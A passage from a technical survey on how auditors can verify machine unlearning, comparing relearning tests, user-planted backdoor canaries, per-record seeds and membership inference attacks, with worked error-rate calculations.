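2. Subtract the same figure for the base model, which never learned any of the facts. This allows for some facts being easier to guess.
3. Do the same for 16 facts that no model ever learned.
4. Exclude the unlearned model if a one-sided rank test shows that it finds the forgotten facts significantly less improbable than the never-learned ones, relative to the base model.

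Many researchers judge unlearning by how well a model matches the retrained reference on the wordings used in training. When Yang and Yeung reworded the facts, candidates that looked adequate by that criterion still retained a good deal of the information. The candidates' scores were 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 2.82 nats makes an answer about 17 times as probable.

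At first, Yang and Yeung combined the screen with two fixed thresholds. The model's average error on the facts it was supposed to keep had to be at most 0.5 nats, and after being taught the forgotten facts again, it had to be within 0.5 nats of the original model. Only three of 820 candidates met all the conditions, but the retrained reference also met them in only one of the 45 cells. It passed the screen in 43 cells, the threshold for retained facts in 11 and the re-teaching threshold in seven.

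The thresholds were too strict. Even the original model, which had learned the facts to keep and forgotten nothing, met the threshold for retained facts in only four cells. An audit with these thresholds would have rejected 44 of 45 providers that had retrained. Any auditor who invents a criterion should first test it on a retrained model, at least on a small scale.

The screen has the opposite weakness, since passing it does not prove forgetting. Of the 322 candidates that passed, 28.0% were statistically equivalent to never having learned the facts, within a margin of 0.93 nats. Their median gap between forgotten and never-learned facts, taken across all 322, was 1.93 nats, a factor of about seven in probability.

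Never-learned facts are a good reference only if the retain set doesn't help a model guess the forgotten ones. TOFU's invented authors don't meet this condition, because a model can guess some of the forgotten answers from the style of the remaining ones. The retrained model had an error of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions, compared with about 8 on new questions. The screen therefore excluded every candidate, because forgetting could not raise any candidate's error to 8. Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, a procedure without access to a retrained model can reliably select well-unlearned models only if the retrained model's error on the forgotten facts can be worked out from what the procedure observes.

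The same thing happens outside language modeling. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the term "deletion floor" for an exactly retrained model's error on the deleted records. This error can be low when similar materials remain in the training data, so good predictions for a deleted material aren't by themselves evidence that the model kept that material's record.

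*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses no reference model. It splits the forget set into two halves and tests whether the model's outputs on them are statistically dependent, which it treats as a sign of training on that data. The reference is therefore independence. This avoids retraining, but an auditor would still want to know how often a model retrained without the forget set fails the test.

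### Retraining noise as a margin

Yang and Yeung based the margin on the variation that retraining itself produces. For each of the five model families, they rebuilt the reference three times in one cell and measured how much the results for individual facts differed between the rebuilt models. They set the margin at the 90th percentile of these differences. It ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93.

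This is the noise-based margin described earlier, which requires a candidate to be only as close to the reference as a second retrained model would be. Yang and Yeung replaced their failed thresholds with it. To be certified, a candidate had to pass the screen, and its median result on the forgotten facts had to be within the margin of the reference. Its damage to retained facts and its re-teaching error also had to stay within the margin of the levels the original model achieved.

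Under these rules, the procedure certified 38 of the 820 candidates, in 15 of the 45 cells, and abstained in the other 30 cells. Abstaining seems right when no candidate is good enough or when the reference is unusable, as with TOFU. A procedure that always had to choose a candidate would have certified the least bad one in each of those 30 cells.

But 29 of the 38 certificates went to the Qwen family, whose retraining was the noisiest. Its margin of 2.92 nats allows an answer to be almost 19 times as probable as in the reference. If the smallest margin, 0.82 nats, had been applied to every family, only four candidates would have passed. A provider with noisier training therefore gets a more lenient audit, and one that controls its own training could add noise on purpose. The estimates are also rough, since each is based on only three rebuilt models.

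Retraining noise works better as a lower limit for the margin than as the margin itself. Suppose the noise is 0.9 nats. If harm to the people concerned would justify a margin of 3 nats, the auditor can use 3. If it would justify only 0.5, a single comparison can't certify anyone reliably, and she should abstain or compare averages over many unlearned and retrained models.

### When the claim is about knowledge

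The references so far concern particular training records, but a provider may instead claim to have removed knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Many documents may contain that knowledge, so it is hard to list the records to leave out of a retraining. Knowledge that no longer appears in the model's answers may also come back quickly if someone who has the weights fine-tunes the model.

Researchers have measured relearning speed since at least 2020, but the speed is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a model relearns a fact in 50 steps, it may have kept the fact, or 50 steps may be enough to teach any model that fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by teaching the model some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

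They define removal strictly. The information that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, is gone only if the weights after unlearning would have had the same distribution had the answer been 1949. To estimate how much information remains, they take facts that nobody could infer from one another and divide them into five groups of 157. After the model has unlearned all of them, they fine-tune it on four groups and test it on the fifth. Fine-tuning can't teach it the answers in the fifth group, so a high score there means that unlearning had hidden those answers rather than removed them.

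Fine-tuning the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The test used facts that the original model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had learned in its original training. The result held for all three unlearning methods tested, at settings that kept the model useful for other tasks.

Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate below 35% for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that had never learned the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same fine-tuning. If the original model scored near 100%, a recovery rate of 35% is therefore close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get, and a reader without the 31.2% figure could mistake lucky guesses for surviving knowledge.

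The publisher's auditor could use this test if she had the weights and many more than 20 questions. She would fine-tune the model on half of them and test it on the rest. But fine-tuning might teach any model to recognize altered sentences, so 50% would no longer be a safe reference value. She would have to compare the result with that of a model that never saw the manuscript but had the same fine-tuning.

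In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of reference matters. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on the English text only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the difference was close to zero. An auditor comparing outputs would have found almost nothing to distinguish the bilingual model from one that had never seen Korean.

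The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster at every rate. So it passes if its outputs are compared with the English-only model's, but fails if the two models' learning speeds are compared. Results were similar when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

As a further control, Lee and colleagues trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same English-only outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This copy and the one that started from the bilingual model had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from what the bilingual model's weights still contained. Those weights needn't have held Korean sentences or facts, since general features that help with Korean would have the same effect.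 The distinction matters little if the claim was that the model had lost its ability in Korean, but it would matter if the claim was about a particular record.

More recent work finds similar conflicts after ordinary unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on harmless data tends to bring back forgotten content, which ideally wouldn't happen with a retrained model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to compare methods that leave nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten questions before fine-tuning, because an increase from 30% is hard to compare with one from 50%.

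In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested the measurements used to check unlearning. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and trained reference models without 48 of those people. Kaleem also built models that were certain to still hold the facts, by freezing their lower layers during unlearning. The answers of these frozen-layer models were almost indistinguishable from those of the reference models. *Linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the city from a model's internal activations, did tell them apart, and so did relearning.

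Kaleem then tested a Qwen model that had unlearned the facts with RMU, a method that pushes internal activations in a random direction. On a scale where 0.5 means a measurement can't distinguish the unlearned model from a never-taught one, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.54 and relearning scored 0.82. The model therefore appeared to have forgotten the facts in the probe tests but not in the relearning test. The evidence against another method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is weaker than Kaleem suggests. NPO's relearning scores on the same model were 0.58 to 0.61, and with 48 people, chance can easily move a score by 0.06. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much such models differ from one another.

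The unlearned models also gave the correct city far too low a probability. It was about 8 nats below the never-taught level for the RMU model and lower still for the others. Kaleem treats this as the same phenomenon as Yang and Yeung's 2.82 nats, but the deviation is in the opposite direction. Yang and Yeung's candidates gave too high a probability to the answers they were meant to forget because they had retained them, while Kaleem's models had suppressed them. This is another reason to test for deviations in both directions.

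Which verdict should count depends on what people can do with the model. If a provider publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so a model said to have had dangerous knowledge removed should have to pass a relearning test. If users can only query the model, a match in outputs covers much more of the risk, provided the auditor also tries new wordings. The relearning test also matters for the many providers that keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune the model.

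## Tests built on planted data

The comparisons so far depend on the trace that training happened to leave, and on knowing how a model without that trace would behave. Users can help with both by planting *canaries*, records marked in a way that only they know, before they hand over their data. The user can make the trace strong, and the reference value is close to chance because a model trained without the mark has not learned to respond to it.

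### Athena's backdoor test

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Athena*, gave the first full version of such a test, two years after their preprint. It uses a *backdoor*, a pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever the pattern is present. With a classifier of handwritten digits, it works like this:

1. The user picks a secret trigger, such as four pixels at random positions, and a random target label, say "7".
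2. The user adds the trigger to some of their images, relabels those images "7", and sends all their data to the provider.
3. Once the model is trained, the user checks that it tends to answer "7" when a new image contains the trigger.
4. The user asks the provider to delete their data.
5. The user sends n new images with the trigger and counts the hits, meaning the answers of "7". If there are at least t hits, the user rejects the claim of deletion.

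How well this test works depends on q, the chance of a hit if the provider deleted the data, and p, the chance of a hit if the provider kept them. With ten digits, q should be about 10%, because a model that hasn't learned the trigger is probably no more likely to answer "7" than any other digit.

If the provider deleted the data, any particular sequence with k hits has probability q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k), and there are C(n, k) such sequences. Adding up the cases that lead to each wrong verdict gives

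false accusation = Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k), summed over k = t, …, n

false certification = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k = 0, …, t − 1

With q = 0.1, p = 0.8, five queries and a threshold of three hits, a provider that deleted the data gets three hits with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, four with probability 0.00045 and five with probability 0.00001, so the false accusation rate is about 0.9%. A provider that kept the data gets no hits with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, one with probability 0.0064 and two with probability 0.0512, so the false certification rate is 5.8%.

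| Queries | Hits needed to accuse | False accusation | False certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16% | 0.64% |

Ten queries about a planted mark are therefore much more informative than the publisher's 20 questions, because 80% is easier to distinguish from 10% than from 50%.

As printed, the formula in *Athena* sets the threshold for an accusation one hit too low. With five queries and a 1% limit on false accusations, it gives a threshold of two hits, at which the actual false accusation rate is 8.1%. The published results appear to use the correct threshold.

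### Results at 30 queries

In the experiments, 5% of users marked half of their records. Sommer and colleagues fixed the false accusation rate at no more than 0.1% and computed the false certification rate for 30 queries. They also repeated the test against a provider that used Neural Cleanse, a standard defence that reconstructs likely triggers and then trains the model to ignore them. The preprint by Sommer and colleagues gives these figures for five datasets:

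| Dataset | q | p | False certification | p with the defence | False certification with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (digits) | 11.0% | 95.6% | 3 × 10⁻²² | 66.6% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FEMNIST (digits, by writer) | 8.5% | 99.98% | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 71.0% | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 7.8% | 95.7% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 75.9% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.08% | 93.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 85.2% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |
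| AG News (articles) | 26.5% | 95.6% | 7 × 10⁻¹² | not applicable | not applicable |

The defence weakened the marks but left the power above 99.99%. The published version added two more defences. The stronger one, SPECTRE, removes unusual records and retrains. It lowered p on CIFAR-10 to 59%, but the false certification rate rose to only 0.03%. By contrast, when Sommer and colleagues applied membership inference to 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 records at the same false accusation level, it failed 95% of the time to detect a provider that had kept the data.

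The marks also survived some training with differential privacy. When 30 EMNIST users worked together at ε = 2, they still had a hit rate of 52% and a false certification rate of 1%. This is consistent with the ceilings on power for certified algorithms, because that ε limits the trace one record can leave, and these users had planted many.

However, a user needs a fair amount of data for this test, so someone who wants a single photograph removed can't use it. When only one EMNIST user took part, 50 marked images gave a false certification rate of 3%, and 100 brought it close to zero.

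### Why the real error rates are higher

A false certification rate of 10⁻²² is calculated from the binomial distribution and holds only if every user's mark has the same p and q. The rates in the table are averages over users. When Sommer and colleagues allowed for differences between users, a CIFAR-10 user acting alone had a false certification rate of 3.8%, compared with the 4 × 10⁻²⁴ computed from the averages. On the six datasets in the published version, the rate ranged from 0.04% to 8.1%. These rates are higher partly because a user in this calculation accuses only if their own estimates of p and q are far enough apart, so an inconclusive test counts as a pass.

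Marks can also collide. Some users whose data had never been in the training set still got high hit rates, probably because another user had chosen a similar trigger and the same label. Such a user would falsely accuse an honest provider. Suppose 1% of users have a colliding mark with a hit rate of 80%. With ten queries and a threshold of five, the overall false accusation rate is then 1.2% instead of 0.16%. More queries can't bring this rate much below 1%, because they all test the same mark on the same model, which gives a more precise hit rate but doesn't show whose data caused it.

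Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results. With three users, the false certification rate was at most 0.04% on every dataset. A user can also plant several triggers with different labels and check the lowest hit rate, since if the provider deleted the data, the hit rate is unlikely to be high by chance for every trigger.

The user also has to estimate p and q. They can estimate p by querying the trained model before asking for deletion. To estimate q, they can try their trigger on the model before sending their data, or later try a new trigger that nobody has planted. The first option seems better where possible because, unlike the second, it can reveal whether their trigger collides with a mark already in the model.

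These estimates are rough if they come from few queries. Suppose the user gets 24 hits in 30 queries with their own trigger and 3 in 30 with a new one. The estimates are again p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, but at 95% confidence for each, p could be as low as 0.64 and q as high as 0.24. Sommer and colleagues recommend calculating with such pessimistic values, which give the ten-query test a false accusation rate of 6.6% and a false certification rate of 10.3%. Using 30 queries and a threshold of 14 hits would lower these rates to 0.5% and 1.5%, which is probably good enough for most purposes.

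The queries also have to be anonymous, because a provider that recognised the user could answer from a separate model trained without their data. Sommer and colleagues propose sending the queries through a network such as Tor.

Most of these experiments simulated deletion by leaving users' data out of training. The error rates therefore apply to a provider that retrains or does nothing, but not to one that uses an approximate method, which may leave a hit rate anywhere in between.

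### Does a missing mark mean that the rest is gone?

A mark that survives is strong evidence that the provider kept at least some marked records, but the loss of a mark is much weaker evidence that the provider deleted the rest of the data the user asked it to remove.

*Athena* has a telling experiment on partial removal. The researchers deleted different shares of the marked CIFAR-10 records before training, to imitate a provider whose defence catches some of them:

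| Share of marked records removed | Hit rate | False certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 50% | 80.6% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 70% | 25.2% | 80% |
| 90% | 10.1% | 99.9% |

A provider that removed 70% of the marked records would pass four times out of five, even though it had trained on the other 30% and on all of the users' ordinary records. The SPECTRE filter usually removed between 40% and 60% of the marked records, so a somewhat better filter could have defeated the test without deleting any ordinary records.

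Approximate unlearning creates a similar problem even if the provider is honest. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used an approximate method to unlearn both backdoored and ordinary images of digits. Accuracy on the backdoored images fell much faster. This makes sense because the model only has to lose the link between a small pattern and a wrong label, while what it learned from an ordinary "3" also helps it to recognise other people's 3s. A user who tested after the backdoor had disappeared, but before the ordinary images had been unlearned, would wrongly conclude that both were gone. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning, found that success in removing planted data also varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

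The opposite error can occur when a user asks for only some of their records to be removed. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the provider retrained without several genuine images, and an earlier backdoor test still had a hit rate of 93% to 100%. This is expected because the marked images were separate records that nobody had asked the provider to delete. A user who treated the backdoor as a test of the whole request would have wrongly accused the provider of failing to delete the genuine images.

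### Marking the records themselves

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to put a mark, which they call a seed, into each genuine record and leave its label unchanged. The provider trains the model on its usual task and also to reconstruct its inputs. The user then trains a small classifier to recognise the seed in the reconstructions. With seeds in 0.6% of the training data, the results were:

| Dataset | Seed detected before deletion | Seed detected after retraining without the records | Wrong seed correctly rejected before deletion |
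|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 0% | 96.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 95.4% | 2.1% | 90.8% |

The first two columns of figures correspond to p and q, and the gap between them is as wide as in *Athena*. The last column shows the risk of false accusations, since on CelebA the classifier mistook a different seed for the user's own 9% of the time.

The provider has to cooperate closely, because it must train the reconstruction part and let users query it. Training took about 40% longer than with no verification. Losing the seed doesn't prove that the model has lost the other information about the record, because the seed is a small part of the picture and a model could lose it while keeping the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that it does, because the model stored both together. In their experiments the seed and the accuracy on seeded records did fall together,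 which makes the seed a better indicator than a separate backdoor.

Another approach is to make each mark testable on its own. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) make two marked versions of each record and publish one at random, which bounds the rate of false accusations without an estimate of q. In *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2025) extend the idea to single records and use it to test two approximate unlearning methods. Neither method removed the records' influence from image classifiers or from CLIP models, which link images to text, even when it reduced the models' usefulness by 10%.

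Marking individual records also lets a user draw conclusions about the unmarked ones. Suppose a user marks 30 records at random, the provider can't tell which they are, and it secretly keeps 10% of the records it was asked to delete. The chance that it deletes all 30 marked records is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the user could test each mark without error, finding none would be good evidence that the provider had kept fewer than 10% of the records. This reasoning is weaker for relabelled backdoor images, because the wrong label makes them easier to spot and unlearn.

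The publisher could have used the text-marking method in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*. Each mark is made of invisible characters and has a cue and a reply. The auditor gives the model the cue and compares how often it produces the planted reply with how often it produces replies that nobody planted. If the model was not trained on the document, the planted reply is no more likely than any of the others to be the most frequent. If the auditor uses 99 unplanted replies and accuses only when the planted one is the most frequent, the false accusation rate is therefore at most 1%. In the paper's experiments, the test detected 96.7% of the marked documents with no false positives.

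Those experiments tested whether a developer had used a document, not whether it had unlearned one. Another risk for an unlearning audit is that a developer's routine cleaning strips invisible characters from its training text, which would remove the mark but leave the manuscript. The publisher would notice only if she had tested for the mark before requesting deletion.

### A signal planted in the deletion request

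All these methods require the user to have marked the data before training, and few people plan for a deletion they may never request. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *EVE*, from the same group as *SMS*, plant the signal later. The user submits slightly altered copies of the data to be forgotten, and the alteration is designed to make unlearning those copies change some other predictions:

1. The user picks target images that the model has never seen and classifies correctly with high confidence.
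2. The user works out how the agreed unlearning algorithm would change the weights, and which changes would make the model misclassify the targets.
3. The user adjusts the forget set, within a limit on how much each pixel can change, until the two sets of changes point in nearly the same direction.
4. The provider unlearns the altered records.
5. The user queries the targets. If the model now gets them wrong, the user concludes that the provider ran the algorithm.

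The null is the reverse of *Athena*'s, namely that the provider did not unlearn. Let m be the number of queries, a the share of targets the model gets wrong, and b the share that random guessing would get wrong, which is (K − 1)/K with K classes. The user accepts the claim of unlearning if

√(m − 1) × (a − b) > T × √(a × (1 − a))

where T is the critical value from the t-distribution, about 1.70 for 30 queries at the 5% level.

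With two classes and 30 queries, the model must get at least 20 targets wrong. A model that gets each target wrong with probability 50% reaches that threshold 4.9% of the time, which is within the test's nominal 5% level. With ten classes, b is 90% and the model must get at least 29 wrong. A model with an error rate of exactly 90% does this 18% of the time, well above the nominal 5%. Wang and colleagues use a normal approximation that they consider valid from 30 queries, but it is poor when the error rate is this close to 100%. An exact binomial test would require all 30 to be wrong.

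A provider that did nothing is still very unlikely to pass, because the user chose targets that the original model gets right, and that model's error rate on them should be far below 90%. The high threshold mostly puts honest providers at risk of failing. A provider whose unlearned model misclassifies 95% of the targets fails the ten-class test about 45% of the time. A test in the style of *Athena* would do better. If the original model gets 20% of the targets wrong and the unlearned model 95%, a threshold of 15 out of 30 gives a false certification rate of about 0.02% and a false accusation rate of practically zero.

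In the experiments, the models misclassified 100% of the targets after unlearning, on four image datasets and with three approximate methods. As a control, the researchers continued ordinary training on the altered records, and the predictions for the targets didn't change. They don't report separate rates of false accusation and false certification. The formula treats the queries as independent, but one alteration is meant to flip the predictions for all the targets, so the query results may well be correlated.

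*EVE* took about 4 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 613 for a backdoor method that has to be in place during training. It lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on MNIST, compared with unlearning the unaltered records. But the user needs to know the unlearning algorithm and have access to the model's gradients, or else build a copy of the model from its answers.

Passing *EVE* shows that the provider processed the altered records, but the original ones may still affect the model. A failure is also ambiguous, because the method works only for approximate unlearning. A provider that retrains from scratch leaves the records out, so the alteration never affects the model and the targets stay correctly classified. The provider would then fail the test despite having used the most thorough method of unlearning.

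## Tests built on membership inference

Most people who ask for deletion never planted anything in their data, so an auditor has to look for the trace that an ordinary record leaves, usually by membership inference. Membership inference began as a privacy attack, in which someone with access to a hospital's model, for example, works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Unlearning researchers use it as a test, and often count the data as forgotten if the attack fails on the forget set.

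### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

The simplest attack uses the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answer for an example. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker guesses that the model trained on any example with a loss below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The guesses were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most certain, only 48% of the guesses were right, because easy images have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them.

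Their *likelihood-ratio attack* (LiRA) judges each example by its own standard:

1. Train many *shadow models*, which imitate the target model, on random halves of the available data. About half of them will have trained on any given example.
2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the right answer and convert it to a scaled confidence, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the scaled ones roughly follow a bell curve.
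3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the example and another to those that didn't.
4. Query the target model, scale its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.

Suppose that for one photograph, the scaled confidence averages 5 in models that trained on it and 2 in models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target model is 99% confident, which scales to 4.6. The likelihood ratio is then exp([(4.6 − 2)² − (4.6 − 5)²] ÷ 2), or about 27, in favour of the model having trained on the photograph.

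With 256 shadow models and a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the images outside the training data, LiRA detected 8.4% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. The loss attack detected practically none at the same false-positive rate. In a version of LiRA that needs less compute, the attacker trains only models without the example and computes how often they are at least as confident on it as the target model. This frequency is an ordinary p-value for the null hypothesis that the target model was never trained on the example.

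### How unlearning changes the question

LiRA's alternative hypothesis is that the model was trained on the example. After unlearning, the alternative is that the model was trained on the example and then unlearned it. Such a model can behave quite differently from one that was only trained on the example, so the shadow models have to go through unlearning as well.

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, set up the test this way for fine-tuned language models. Their null is that the model was retrained without the forget set, and their statistic, LiRA-Forget, multiplies the ratios for all the forgotten examples:

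Λ = product over the forget set of [density of the loss in unlearned models ÷ density of the loss in retrained models]

The experiments used forget sets of up to 20 examples and only ten shadow models, so the fitted curves are rough. Multiplying the ratios also treats the losses as independent. If a random seed raised the loss on all 20 examples together, the formula would treat that one chance effect as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

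Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, call their version U-LiRA and distinguish three possibilities: the model was never trained on the example, was trained on it and then unlearned it, or was trained on it and still retains it. They mostly test the first against the second, as is usual in unlearning research, but an auditor also has to consider the third.

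Suppose the unlearning algorithm overshoots, so that the scaled confidence for the photograph averages −1 in unlearned models. The table gives both likelihood ratios for three models a provider might present. A ratio above 1 counts against the provider.

| Model's confidence in the right answer | LiRA: trained on it vs never saw it | U-LiRA: unlearned it vs never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% (typical if the provider did nothing) | 90 | 1 in 730,000 |
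| 88% (typical after retraining) | 1 in 90 | 1 in 90 |
| 50% (unlearned, with some overshoot) | 1 in 36,000 | 4.5 |

The overshooting model would pass if the auditor used only LiRA, and the provider that did nothing would pass if the auditor used only U-LiRA. The auditor should therefore compute both and certify only if both ratios are low.

### What the averages had hidden

Before U-LiRA, most researchers attacked unlearned models with a single rule for all examples. Hayes and colleagues compared their attack, U-LiRA, with the strongest single-rule attack they could find. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. They used half as shadow models and half as targets.

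Without any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55% against the two best unlearning methods, which looks like near-complete forgetting. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods similarly. An attack that needs little compute may therefore be good enough for choosing between methods, even when it is too weak to certify any of them.

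The researchers found a similar gap between the two attacks for language models. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones, which were random strings, private facts and false answers. They then tried to unlearn the invented examples one group at a time. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at or above 80% except on the random strings. With one unlearning method, these were hardest to detect after two passes, but by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before unlearning, because the model assigned them far too low a probability.

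The averages also hid differences between individual images. Every method made some of the forgotten images easier to detect than before. One method also did this to nearly 70% of the retain set, the images nobody had asked to remove. The verdict on a single image can even depend on the order of the training batches. For one image that U-LiRA usually detected, Hayes and colleagues built 100 unlearned models that differed only in that order, and the attack missed the image in ten of them.

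Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, object that U-LiRA uses the wrong reference. Unlearning other people's records can change a model's output even for a record it was never trained on, so a retrained model isn't the right comparison for every purpose. Their framework, RULI, has two tests. To measure what an outsider could learn, the first compares a forgotten record with one that was never in the training data, using models that have all been through unlearning. The second compares unlearned models with retrained ones to measure how well unlearning imitates retraining. The criticism fits U-LiRA's algorithm as published, but in Hayes and colleagues' image experiments, the models never trained on a given image had apparently been through unlearning too.

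RULI also targets the records that models memorise most strongly, mixed in with ordinary ones. A random sample would mostly contain records that had little effect on the model even before unlearning. Against an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, RULI detected at least 20% of the forgotten CIFAR images at a 1% false-alarm rate, and up to 54% of short text sequences from Wikipedia articles.

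*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA is much less precise on models trained with good protection against overfitting, and that the records it flags at very strict thresholds often change from run to run. A single flagged record is therefore weak evidence for an accusation. The ranking of records by risk is more stable, so an auditor could use it to choose which records to test.

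### Why a failed attack proves little

Attackers and auditors need different things from a membership inference test. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend judging attacks by how many members they identify when false alarms are very rare.

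An auditor wrongly accuses a provider when the test raises a false alarm and wrongly certifies a deletion when it misses a member. At the threshold where LiRA detects 8.4% of members, an impressive rate for an attacker, an auditor would have a 91.6% chance of passing a provider that had kept a CIFAR-10 image. If 20% of deletion claims are false, a pass lowers the chance that a given claim is false only to 18.6%. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that evaluators of unlearning hope attacks on removed data will have a low success rate, while attackers hope for a high one, so an evaluator has little incentive to look for a stronger attack.

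The average of 8.4% covers both unusual images that LiRA nearly always detects and ordinary ones it nearly always misses. The shadow models tell the auditor which kind she has. If the two bell curves for a record are equally wide, the distance between their centres determines the power against a provider that did nothing. With a 5% false accusation rate and 20% of claims false:

| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | Power | Chance that the claim is false after a pass |
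|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 26% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 64% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 91% | 2.3% |

The earlier cost ratio of 10 to 1 allows a chance of up to 9%, so the curves must be about two standard deviations apart. For records with less separation, she should return "undecided" even if the model appears to have forgotten them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Has Approximate Machine Unlearning been evaluated properly?*, designed a test around the auditor's needs. They aim to recognise as many truly removed records as possible while very rarely certifying one that is still there. Their auditor already knows that the record was in the original model and can query both that model and the new one. One of their scores uses h, the share of never-trained records on which a model is more confident than on the record in question:

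score = (1 + h in the new model − h in the original model) ÷ 2

A high score indicates removal. If h rises from 0.02 to 0.60, for example, the score is 0.79. Wang and colleagues tried the test on models retrained without the removed records. At a false certification rate of one in 100,000, it identified far more of those records as removed than LiRA did, and it needed no shadow models. But a model that has forgotten too much scores even higher than a retrained one, because its confidence in the record is lower than in almost any record outside its training data. The test therefore needs an upper limit on the score before an auditor can use it on approximate unlearning methods.

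Stronger attacks reduce the problem but can't remove it, because a later attack may find leakage they missed. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) states that its own tests "cannot certify the absence of residual membership leakage".

### Can an outsider prove anything?

So a failed attack is weak evidence of forgetting. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a successful one is weak evidence too, at least against a commercial model. Their accuser is a data owner who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on their work. The argument runs as follows:

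1. The accuser has to show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used the data.
2. This false accusation rate is a probability over models trained without the data, with the data held fixed.
3. To measure it, someone has to train such models, which takes the rest of the training data, the training procedure and a great deal of computing power.
4. An outsider has none of these for a large commercial model.
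5. No substitute gives the same probability.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, because accusers do use substitutes. The usual one is to run the test on other material that the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training ended, and count the false alarms. But newer articles cover different events, so the test results may differ for that reason alone. Even a perfectly matched collection can give the wrong estimate. Suppose models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it half the time by chance, and always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen article. An accuser who tests only the other articles would estimate a false accusation rate of zero, when the true rate for that article is 50%.

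Another substitute is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because their publication led to reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles that would be in its training data.

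*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) shows how a developer could exploit this weakness in court. When an attack correctly flags a training image, it also tends to flag similar images from outside the training data. Rezaei and Liu found or generated such lookalikes, and the false alarm rate on them was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. The developer could show these lookalikes to the judge and argue that the test can't tell which image was used.

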